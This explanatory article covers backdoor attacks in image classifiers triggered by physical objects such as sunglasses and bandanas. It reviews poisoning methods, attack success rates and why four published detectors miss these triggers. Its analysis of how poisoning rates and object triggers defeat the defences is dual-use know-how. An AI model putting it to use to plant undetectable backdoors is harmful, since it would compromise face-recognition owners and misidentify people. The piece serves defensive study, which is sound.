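# Detecting backdoors triggered by physical objects: what a robust defence would have to assume

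## Backdoors and physical triggers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that makes the model give an output of the attacker's choosing whenever a certain cue, called the trigger, appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its owner expects, which makes backdoors hard to find. In computer vision, a trigger can be digital or physical. An attacker adds a digital trigger, such as a small square of bright pixels in one corner, to the image file after the camera has taken the picture. A physical trigger is part of the scene the camera records, such as sunglasses on a face, a sticker on a road sign, a marking or a light. Researchers have worked mostly on digital triggers, although an attacker outside the laboratory would often find a physical one easier to use.

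### How poisoning plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a neural network that uses the pixels of a picture to assign it one of a fixed set of labels. It learns from labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Training does not check whether the labels are correct, so an attacker who can slip examples into the training set can teach the network an extra rule.

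Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration. They copied some of the training pictures, added a small pattern to each copy, changed its label to the one they wanted the network to give (the target label), and trained the network on these poisoned examples together with the ordinary ones. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used the same method with photographs of real objects, and wrote the training objective as a sum of two losses:

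$$\min_{\theta}\;\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta,x'_j,y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the loss on a single example. The first sum runs over n clean pictures with their correct labels, and the second over m poisoned pictures, all with the target label y_t. The injection rate is the poisoned share of the training data, m/(n+m).

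The attacker doesn't have to change the training procedure. Whoever trains the model minimises the loss over the whole set, including the poisoned pictures. To get a low loss on both the clean and the poisoned pictures, the network needs a feature that the poisoned ones share and the clean ones lack, and the trigger is such a feature. Training also looks normal from outside. Wenger and colleagues found that the settings that gave a low loss on clean data also embedded the backdoor, and that the clean loss followed much the same course with or without it.

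Researchers judge an attack by its success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, and by the model's clean accuracy, which is measured on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits to read one digit as another whenever a single bright pixel appeared in the corner. The backdoored networks gave the attacker's label on more than 99.9% of triggered digits, and their error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's. A buyer who tests such a model only on their own clean images will not notice the backdoor.

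In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have wrong labels. For example, a photograph of one employee in sunglasses might be labelled with another employee's name. A person who checks the pictures against their labels can catch this. Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, made this check ineffective by keeping every label plausible to a human and altering the pictures so that they were hard for the network to classify without the trigger. Attacks in which every label is correct are called clean-label. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes that they typically need more poisoned examples, but considers them more realistic, since an attacker who can supply pictures often cannot control how someone else labels them.

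### From the object to the model

To use a digital trigger, the attacker needs access to the running system to edit the image somewhere between the camera and the model. A physical trigger removes that requirement. The attacker wears the trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, and the camera photographs it along with the face. The camera's software compresses the image, the system crops and resizes it, and the model receives pixels that already include the trigger. Poisoned images can enter the training data the same way. In *SoK*, a review of 183 defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who puts stickers on stop signs in the hope that somebody will photograph them for a training set.

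An attacker who uses a physical object as the trigger loses control over how it looks to the model. The object can turn, move nearer or farther away, fall into shadow or go out of focus, whereas a digital pattern can have the same pixels in the same place every time. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) tested how such changes affect a backdoor, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs. Their trigger was a black-and-grey square of three by three pixels, always in the same corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also cut the rate sharply, though brightening them made little difference. They then printed some triggered images and photographed them from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed, but one trained with the trigger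 in varied positions and sizes worked on every photograph. This last test used only a handful of prints, but it fits the earlier measurements. The fragility comes from training on one fixed pattern, and an attacker can remove it by varying the trigger during training.

The first tests with real objects were small. Gu and colleagues poisoned an object detector, a vision model that finds and labels the objects in a scene, by pasting images of stickers onto pictures of US road signs. They then tested whether the backdoor worked outside the dataset by sticking a yellow Post-it note on one stop sign near their office and taking a single photograph. The model labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

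Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested real glasses as triggers. They photographed five friends from five angles, in sunglasses and in reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. They tested on one person at a time, keeping that person's face out of the poisoned data. The attack could work, but how well depended on the wearer and the object. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned examples were enough for a 100% success rate on two of the five people, but even 200 were not enough for the other three. The attack was less successful with the reading glasses, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

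### The study by Wenger and colleagues

The founding study of physical triggers is a paper on face recognition that Wenger and colleagues presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2021. No public dataset showed the same objects on many different people, so they took 3,205 photographs of 10 volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven ordinary objects. They used a phone and photographed the volunteers indoors and outdoors, against different backgrounds. The attacker in their experiments could add wrongly labelled photographs of every volunteer to the training data, but could not control the training and knew nothing about the network.

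They attacked three common network types, each pre-trained on a large collection of faces and then adapted to the ten volunteers. They repeated every attack with each volunteer as the target. The table gives the average attack success rate at a 25% injection rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Models without a backdoor reached 99–100% clean accuracy and gave the target label about 10% of the time, as expected with ten people.

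| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

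Six of the seven objects worked, with success above 90% in every case except white tape on DenseNet. Wenger and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is fair for VGG16 but understates the effect on the other two networks, where the dots and tattoos lowered accuracy by seven to ten points. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop, but one who had only the backdoored model might well assume 90% was normal.

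The earrings failed because of their position, not their size, since the tattoos were about as small and did well. Maps of the image regions that drove the networks' decisions showed that even the models trained on earring photographs relied mostly on the face. The researchers then moved the objects digitally and retrained the models. VGG16 reached 99% attack success with the earring in the middle of the face and kept its full clean accuracy. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck reduced attack success from 99% to 81% and clean accuracy from 100% to 90%.

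The drop in clean accuracy is the more telling half of that result. If the network makes little use of the region where the trigger sits, it has to reduce the attack loss in some other way, and Wenger and colleagues believe that it ties facial features in the poisoned photographs to the target label. Clean photographs with those features then get the target label too. This also accounts for the odd DenseNet figure in the table, where earrings "succeed" 85% of the time in a model that misidentifies more than a third of clean photographs. (NIST names earrings beside sunglasses as an example of a physical trigger from this study, without mentioning that they did badly.)

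The attack's success rate stayed high when the test photographs were blurred, compressed or noisy, especially for the sunglasses and the bandana, and sometimes even when clean accuracy had visibly dropped. The backdoor also worked 95% of the time on stills from video of volunteers wearing the bandana, filmed in a setting that did not appear in the training photographs.

Wenger and colleagues put the required injection rate for face recognition at 15–25%, whereas Chen and colleagues had needed only about 50 poisoned examples among some 600,000 for a digital pattern. But Wenger and colleagues used a far smaller dataset. They trained on four-fifths of their 535 clean photographs, so an injection rate of 25% meant adding roughly 140 poisoned ones, which a single dishonest contributor could supply. In a further test, they mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and let the attacker poison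 only a quarter of the volunteers' share, with a public figure as the target. Sunglasses still succeeded every time and the bandana 98% of the time, though white tape fell to 68%. In a small trial on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks, a smiley sticker used as the trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time at an injection rate of 10%.

Physical objects can trigger a backdoor by accident because other people own similar things, a problem that digital patterns mostly avoid. The researchers photographed volunteers in 26 other accessories, and more than half of these set off the bandana backdoor over half the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, but only because three of the ten volunteers wore glasses in their clean photographs. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time.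 A model that keeps mistaking people in hats for the same colleague is likely to arouse suspicion. An attacker can reduce accidental triggers by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects, but this takes more work and more inserted data, and it did not eliminate accidental triggers entirely in the bandana test.

Wenger and colleagues tested whether an attacker could avoid the laborious work of photographing many people with the same object. They pasted images of the sunglasses and the bandana onto clean photographs, trained models on the edited images, and tested them on people wearing the real objects. Success with the real objects closely tracked success with the pasted ones. Chen and colleagues had found that they also needed some real photographs, but they had deliberately made the glasses in their edited images faint. The finding makes poisoning much easier. It also suggests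 that defenders could use pasted objects as stand-ins in their own tests. Later work with real objects has examined this shortcut more closely.

These results show that physical backdoors can work once an attacker has poisoned the training data, but not how often that happens. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. The real cases NIST lists involve a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of them a vision system. The attack on faces was also dirty-label, so a person who patiently compared faces with names would have found the poisoned images.

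### Where a defender can look

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, during training, in the finished model, or in each input as it arrives. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) both sort defences this way. The defender's access determines which of these checks are possible.

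Checking the training data requires access to the pictures and their labels. Many methods also train a model on the suspect data and examine its internal activations, the values its neurons take for each picture. If poisoned examples stand out, the defender can remove them and train again. Defending the training process requires both the data and full control over how the model learns from them. A network often fits poisoned examples unusually early, so some of these methods isolate the examples it fits earliest and make it unlearn them.

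Someone who has downloaded a model, or paid another firm to train it, usually has access only to the finished model, not to the training data or process. A defender with white-box access can read the model's weights and activations, while one with black-box access can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Defences for a finished model commonly also need a small set of trusted, clean pictures. Input checks can work with black-box access because they observe how the deployed model responds to each picture, but they have to be quick, and every false alarm delays a legitimate user.

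Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% work on the finished model and 33% work during training, while few act purely on the data before training. Abad and colleagues regret this, because a defence that starts from a finished model assumes that the attack has already succeeded, and they consider the earlier stages more effective. The stage also matters for physical triggers because pictures of the object appear in the poisoned training data and in the input at the moment of the attack. A defender who has only the finished model's weights must work out what the object might be without having seen it. Access to these pictures does not guarantee detection, however. Wenger and colleagues tried two defences on the training data, one on the finished model and one on incoming inputs, and none of the four reliably caught the physical triggers.

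## Why defences made for digital triggers miss physical objects

The four defences were Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. They date from 2018 and 2019, and their developers tested them on digital triggers, mostly with excellent results. Each one looks for a particular trace of the backdoor, so it works only on triggers that leave that trace.

Wenger and colleagues considered seven published defences and kept these four, partly because the developers had released code that would run on a face-recognition model. They left out the earrings, which had failed as a trigger, and tested the other six objects at an injection rate of 25%, with each of the ten volunteers as the target in turn. In the table, the Neural Cleanse column gives the share of backdoored models that the defence flagged. Each object had ten targets, so 10% in that column means one model. The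 Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering columns give the share of poisoned training examples that each defence found, and the STRIP column gives the share of triggered inputs caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
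| Face tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to the triggers being real objects. That is only part of the explanation, and how much it explains varies by defence.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

A trigger has to work on any picture, and Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, a paper from 2019, saw that this gives the attacker's label a shortcut. In an ordinary face-recognition model, somebody who wants every photograph to come out as "Alice" has to change a lot of pixels. If the model has a backdoor for Alice, adding the trigger is enough. Write δ_i for the smallest change that makes the model give label i to any picture, t for the target label and |T_t| for the size of the trigger. Then

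$$\delta_t \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\,\delta_i$$

The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works. The right-hand one is the assumption that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed to force any other label.

The defender needs the finished model and some clean pictures. Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which is a full-sized picture, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original at each pixel. For row i, column j and colour channel c, the altered picture is

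$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. For each label y, the defence then searches for the smallest mask, together with a pattern, that turns the clean pictures X into that label:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y,\,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,|m|$$

Here f is the model, ℓ is the loss and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures still got the label. Using optimisation to find an input change that forces a trained model to give one output is known as trigger inversion.

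The search produces one mask size s_y for every label. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any of them is unusually small, using an outlier score:

$$A_y=\frac{|s_y-\mathrm{med}(s)|}{1.4826\times \mathrm{med}\big(|s-\mathrm{med}(s)|\big)}$$

The numerator is the distance between a label's mask size and the median mask size, and the denominator is the median of these distances across all labels. The constant puts the denominator on the scale of a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label whose mask is smaller than the median and whose score is above 2.

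Take a model with ten labels, and suppose that the nine labels without a backdoor need masks of 1,700, 1,800 and so on up to 2,500 pixels (all these sizes are invented). If the trigger is a small patch, the search might find a mask of 400 pixels for the tenth label. The median of the ten sizes is 2,050, the tenth mask is 1,650 below it, and the median distance is 250. The score is

$$A=\frac{1650}{1.4826\times 250}\approx 4.5$$

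which is far above the threshold. Now suppose the trigger is a large object and the smallest mask that has the same effect covers 1,600 pixels. The median and the median distance stay the same, but the score drops to 450/370.65, or about 1.2. The target label still has the smallest mask of the ten, yet the model passes as clean. With these numbers, any mask above roughly 1,300 pixels would escape.

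A large trigger does not always need a large mask, however, because the trigger's size is only an upper limit on the mask's size. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four with a white square covering about 1% of the picture and two with triggers covering 7%. All six scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. One of the 7% triggers was a square of 3,481 pixels, and the search found a mask of only 311 pixels that had the same effect.

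Size is also a poor explanation for the results with real objects. The tattoos were among the smallest triggers, and Neural Cleanse missed them in every model. The likelier cause is that the search tries one pattern, with the same pixels in the same place on every picture. A photographed object never looks quite the same twice, so the network learns to respond to a range of appearances, and there may be no small fixed pattern that sets off the backdoor on nearly every face. Dot stickers, with their flat colours, are perhaps the closest of the six to a digital patch, and Neural Cleanse caught them most often. Wenger and colleagues did not test this explanation, but others have described the same limitation. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), point out that existing inversion methods look for a static pattern in the picture and miss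 triggers such as a change of image style. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a similar search for the smallest change and stated that they did not intend it for visible objects that look innocent in the scene. (A search restricted to real objects is a different approach, with defences of its own.)

Neural Cleanse can also miss small digital patches. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained four large networks on CIFAR-10 and on German road signs, using a plain white shape covering 3.5% of the picture as the trigger. Neural Cleanse told the backdoored model from the clean one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both models in two and passed both in the other five. Qiu and colleagues also proved that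 its score can't reveal a backdoor in a model with two labels. The two mask sizes are always equally far from their median, so the score is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search for a trigger can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss patches it was designed to find, or produce a "trigger" for a label that nobody has poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an aeroplane and made the model classify images as "airplane".

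Incorrect settings could also produce failures like these, but they are unlikely to have caused the results on real objects, because three of the six people who ran the study of physical triggers had helped develop Neural Cleanse.

### STRIP: blending the input with other pictures

*STRIP* describes an input check that needs only black-box access and a supply of clean pictures. Like Neural Cleanse, it relies on the trigger working on any picture, which implies that the trigger should still work when the rest of the picture is spoiled. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that reads handwritten digits and has a backdoor for the label 7. When they blended a clean 8 with other digits, the model's answer kept changing, but when they did the same with an 8 that carried the trigger, the answer was 7 every time.

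The defence makes N copies of the incoming picture, blends each with a different clean picture, and passes them all to the model. For copy n, the model gives each label i a probability y_{n,i}. STRIP averages the entropy of these outputs, a measure of how uncertain they are:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

M is the number of labels. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all the probability on a single label for each copy. With ten labels, it reaches about 3.3 if the model gives every label equal probability each time. The defence flags an input with low entropy as triggered.

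The defender chooses an acceptable false positive rate and sets the entropy threshold using only clean pictures. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, clean pictures had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was 0.28. Every triggered picture had an entropy below 0.00000001, and STRIP caught them all. It also caught every triggered picture in the road sign experiment. Its worst result at the same false positive rate was on handwritten digits with a nine-pixel square as the trigger, where it missed 1.85% of triggered inputs. On the road signs, ten copies of each picture were enough, and checking them added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

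Wenger and colleagues tested STRIP against real objects at a 5% false alarm rate, and it caught between 11% and 41% of triggered inputs. Flagging 5% of pictures at random would have caught 5% of the triggered ones, so the result for the outlined tattoo is not much better than chance. Wenger and colleagues explain that a bright digital pattern stays visible when STRIP blends the input with another picture, whereas a real object fades into that picture. The model's answers then vary much as they do for a clean face.

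Fading can't be the whole reason, because neither faintness nor large size by itself defeated STRIP in tests by Gao and colleagues. When they made a small trigger 90% transparent, barely visible even before blending, STRIP missed only 0.1% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 0.5%. When the trigger was a cartoon cat spread over the whole picture at 70% transparency, STRIP separated triggered from clean inputs without error, though by a thin margin. The highest entropy for a triggered input was 0.0024, and the lowest for a clean one was 0.0035.

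In both of those tests, the network had trained on the same faint pixels in the same place and had become extremely sensitive to them. Wenger and colleagues' networks had trained on solid objects that looked a little different in every photograph. Blending turns a pair of sunglasses into a half-transparent pair with somebody else's eyes showing through, which is unlike anything in the training data. Of all the defences, STRIP is the one whose misses are most convincingly explained by the trigger being physical. Larger objects did not help the attacker here either. STRIP caught the sunglasses and the bandana about as often as the tape, and far more often than the tattoos.

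STRIP also needs the trigger to work on everybody, or nearly everybody. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss a backdoor that responds only when the trigger appears on certain classes of picture, and they left such attacks out of scope. The objects in the study of faces were meant to work on any wearer, so this limitation does not explain the misses.

### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures: looking for two groups

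Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data by examining, one label at a time, the activations of a model trained on that data. Both assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in those activations. This is a reasonable assumption because the model recognises a clean photograph of Alice by her features. If a poisoned photograph shows Bob in sunglasses with the label "Alice", the model answers "Alice" because of the sunglasses, and Bob's features are still present.

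Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, took the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output, and compressed them to ten numbers per picture. They then split the pictures with each label into two clusters, C₁ and C₂, using k-means, a standard method that places the groups so that their members lie as close as possible to the group's average:

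$$\min_{C_1,C_2}\;\sum_{k=1}^{2}\;\sum_{i\in C_k}\lVert a_i-\mu_k\rVert^2$$

Here a_i is the compressed activation of picture i, and μ_k is the average of cluster k.

K-means always returns two clusters, even if every picture is clean, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is poison. One rule compares the clusters' sizes. Clean labels split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, so a small cluster of poison stands out. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and treats the smaller cluster as poison if the score is above about 0.10 to 0.15. The most reliable but slowest rule was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and see how it labels those pictures. A model trained without the poison should label Bob in sunglasses as Bob.

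On handwritten digits with 10% poison, Activation Clustering sorted 99.97% of examples correctly. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%, so the separation came from what the network had learned. The method also sorted every example correctly on US road signs with an image of a Post-it note pasted onto the stop signs. But *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls Activation Clustering's decision rules unreliable for backdoor attacks in general, including those with digital triggers.

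Spectral Signatures replaces clustering with a test for outliers. For each label, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, took the activation vector R(x_i) of every picture and subtracted the average R̂. They then found the direction v in which the vectors vary most, known as the top singular direction. A picture's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

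$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender estimates an upper limit ε on the fraction of a label's pictures that are poisoned, removes the 1.5ε fraction with the highest scores, and retrains the model from scratch.

To see why this should work, suppose that a fraction ε of the pictures with one label are poisoned, and that Δ is the difference between the average activations of the clean and the poisoned pictures. The covariance of the whole set, which describes how far the activations spread in each direction, is

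$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds spread along the line between the two averages. If the gap is large enough, the top singular direction turns towards that line, and the scores separate the groups. Tran and colleagues proved that separation follows if ε is below one half and

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

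where σ² limits the variance within each group in any direction. At 10% poison, the averages must then be nearly eight times σ apart, and at 5% nearly eleven. (The condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Tran and colleagues made no effort to find the best constant.) On CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 5% or 10% of one label with single pixels and small shapes, the method usually removed all or nearly all of the poison. In one of the worst runs it left 57 of 250 poisoned examples, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74% to 2%.

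### When most of the pictures with a label are poisoned

The proof for Spectral Signatures requires ε to be below one half, and two of the rules in Activation Clustering treat the smaller cluster as the poison. The experiments with real objects broke this condition. An injection rate of 25% describes the whole training set, but every poisoned photograph goes to a single label. With K labels of equal size and an overall injection rate of ρ, the poisoned share of the target label is

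$$\varepsilon=\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/K}$$

With ten people and a poisoning rate of 25%, poisoned photographs make up 77% of the target label's training data (about 143 poisoned and 43 clean). With ten labels, poisoned photographs outnumber clean ones in the target label once the overall rate passes 1/11, or about 9%. A reliable attack on this dataset needed a rate of 15–25%, which would always have broken the condition that poisoned photographs be a minority in that label.

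When most of the photographs under a label are poisoned, Spectral Signatures would remove the clean ones first, even if the two groups were perfectly distinct. The average of the whole set moves towards the larger group, so the clean photographs end up farther from it. At 77% poison, the centre of the clean group is 0.77 of the gap between the two groups away from the overall average, and the centre of the poisoned group is only 0.23 of the gap away. Because the score is a squared distance, a typical clean photograph scores about eleven times as high as a poisoned one along the line between the two centres. The instruction to remove 1.5ε of the pictures also can't be followed at this level, because it would mean removing more than the whole label.

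Spectral Signatures detected 41–45% of the poisoned examples. This figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate, which the study does not give, because discarding 43% of the photographs at random would also remove about 43% of the poisoned ones. When Wenger and colleagues removed the flagged data and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. This small drop is unsurprising, because even if the defence had removed no clean photographs, about 80 poisoned ones would have remained. That is an injection rate of 16%, which is enough for the attack to work.

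The study reports false positive rates of 58–74% for Activation Clustering. The defence found only 41–54% of the poison on average, so it flagged a larger share of clean examples than of poisoned ones. A rule that flags the smaller cluster as poisoned would err in this direction if the smaller cluster were the clean one. The results do not prove that this happened, and they varied widely with the choice of target, with standard deviations of 17 to 31 points. But they also do not show that poisoned and clean photographs were inseparable.

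### The evidence from activations

Wenger and colleagues believed that photographs with and without the trigger object were hard to separate, and they supported this by measuring the Pearson correlation between the network's activations for each kind. This correlation is 1 if the two sets of values rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The results ranged from 0.33 to 0.86, which the researchers considered high. They think this is because a real object may already be among the features a network uses for clean pictures, whereas a digital pattern is not.

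The measurements are weaker support for this than they look. According to the caption, all of them come from one VGG16 model with a sunglasses backdoor. The other five objects were not triggers in that model, and there was no particular reason for them to change its activations much. The sunglasses, the only real trigger, had the lowest correlations, at 0.60 in the last convolutional layer and 0.33 in the last fully connected one. (Convolutional layers pick out visual features, and fully connected layers combine them into a decision.)

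The figures for the convolutional layer are even less informative about the backdoor. Because the dataset was small, Wenger and colleagues adjusted only the last two layers of the pre-trained network, which in VGG16 are fully connected. The poisoned photographs therefore never changed the convolutional weights, and the convolutional activations would have been the same in a model without a backdoor.

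There is also no figure for a digital trigger in the same network, so we can't tell whether a correlation of 0.33 is high. Even a high correlation does not rule out separation. Two groups of pictures can produce similar activations on thousands of neurons but consistently different ones on a few, and a test along the right direction would still tell the groups apart. Tran and colleagues' proof requires the gap between the groups' averages to be large compared with the spread within each group, which a correlation does not measure.

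The idea that real objects overlap with ordinary features is still plausible, partly because many accessories set off the bandana backdoor by accident. Related evidence comes from natural backdoors, which are ordinary features of unpoisoned data that happen to work like a trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a test of Activation Clustering on them. The silhouette scores for sets of clean pictures overlapped with those for sets that also contained triggered ones, and many of the clean sets scored higher. Triggered pictures therefore need not form a separate group when the trigger is a feature the network already uses. However, a search generated these triggers, so they were not photographs of objects, and nobody had poisoned the models.

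Wenger and colleagues did not try to make their photographs evade these defences, but an attacker can design poisoned examples whose activations overlap with those of clean ones. This breaks latent separability for digital triggers too.

### The missing comparison with a digital trigger

Testing a digital patch on the same ten faces, with the same network and injection rate, would have separated most of these causes, but the study does not include this simple control. Its claim that the defences work on digital triggers rests on earlier papers, which used different data and training methods.

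One of the earlier Neural Cleanse experiments closely resembles the later tests in which it failed. Wang and colleagues tested the defence on a face-recognition model for 65 public figures, which also used a pre-trained VGG16 network and pictures of the same size. The injection rates, 10–20%, were similar too. Neural Cleanse detected the trigger, a white square of 24 by 24 pixels. The high injection rate therefore doesn't explain the later failures. Nor does the small number of labels, since the defence had also succeeded on ten handwritten digits. The earlier experiment used more training pictures (5,850 against fewer than 600) and trained more layers (four against two), but the trigger itself seems the most likely explanation.

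STRIP has no such close match. Gao and colleagues trained small networks on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or less, and those networks could develop features specifically for the trigger. When only a network's last two layers are retrained, the backdoor has to be built from features that already distinguish faces, so blending might disrupt it more easily. That effect would come from the small dataset as much as from the object, but many real systems would share it because adapting a pre-trained network is common practice.

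The high share of poisoned photographs is enough to explain the poor results of the two defences that work on the training data, whatever the trigger is. A fair test of latent separability with real objects would need many more clean photographs for the target label. With 1,000 clean photographs, the same 143 poisoned ones would make up about 13% of the label, close to the shares at which both methods had succeeded on digital triggers. Wenger and colleagues also planted backdoors in models for larger groups of people, in one case with up to 500 labels, but they ran the defences only on the models for ten people.

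No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried the four defences on real objects with such a control, so newer work neither confirms nor overturns the 2021 figures. *SCRUB-FL* (June 2026), a defence that makes models unlearn backdoors, still relies on the assumption behind Spectral Signatures that a trigger gives poisoned examples a consistent shared feature. It therefore scores training examples along the top singular direction.

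## Why every defence needs an assumption

Each of the four defences assumes that a backdoor leaves a particular trace. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can catch every backdoor without an assumption of this kind.

Robust statistics is the study of how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. In its standard problem, most of the data come from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. The solutions depend on knowing something about that distribution. If clean measurements follow a bell curve, for example, a cluster of points far out in the tail is suspect. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures apply this idea to pictures, but nobody has a formal description of how the pictures in a dataset are distributed, so there is no agreed standard for judging a poisoned picture out of place.

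Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes a picture and returns 1 or 0. One such function might return 1 if the picture shows cat ears and 0 if it doesn't. A function that returns 1 when the picture contains the trigger also fits this definition. They conclude that, without knowing more about the data, a defender cannot tell a trigger from a feature that was already there.

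### Hats on cats and a tennis ball

In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. This is a backdoor by the usual definition, even though the poisoned examples are correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats.

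The other example involves no poisoning. A model trained on the original ImageNet tends to predict "tennis ball" when somebody adds a small tennis ball to a picture of another object. Deer antlers have a similar effect in models trained on CIFAR-10. These are natural backdoors, and anyone who notices one can exploit it.

The tennis ball example shows that a feature no attacker planted can work like a trigger. The hats show that an attacker can plant a trigger that fits the picture, but they are weaker evidence that the planted examples are impossible to spot, because the pictures are only "somewhat realistic" and pasting can leave traces at the edges. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that more careful editing or an image generator would solve this. Their general claim, that triggers and features are indistinguishable, rests on argument and examples rather than a theorem.

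Suppose a training set contains 200 pictures of cats in hats. An attacker may have added the hats, or some owners may like dressing up their cats. If the pictures are the same in both cases, a backdoor detector that uses only the training set must return the same result in both, so it is wrong in one of them. To do better, the defender needs outside information, such as how often cats wear hats or who supplied the pictures.

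This reasoning applies only when the innocent explanation is believable. If a photograph of Bob in sunglasses is labelled "Alice", anyone who knows Bob can see that the label is wrong. But that person also uses outside information about what Bob looks like, and assumes that honest contributors label their pictures correctly.

### Why physical objects are the hard case

A defender looking for a digital patch already knows that cameras hardly ever produce the same few bright pixels in the same corner of unrelated pictures, and so can treat such a pattern as foreign. The defender can't treat sunglasses this way, because a face-recognition system has to recognise employees who wear them. Sunglasses therefore belong in the clean training pictures, and the network needs some way to represent them. A picture of the attacker wearing a pair is also an ordinary photograph.

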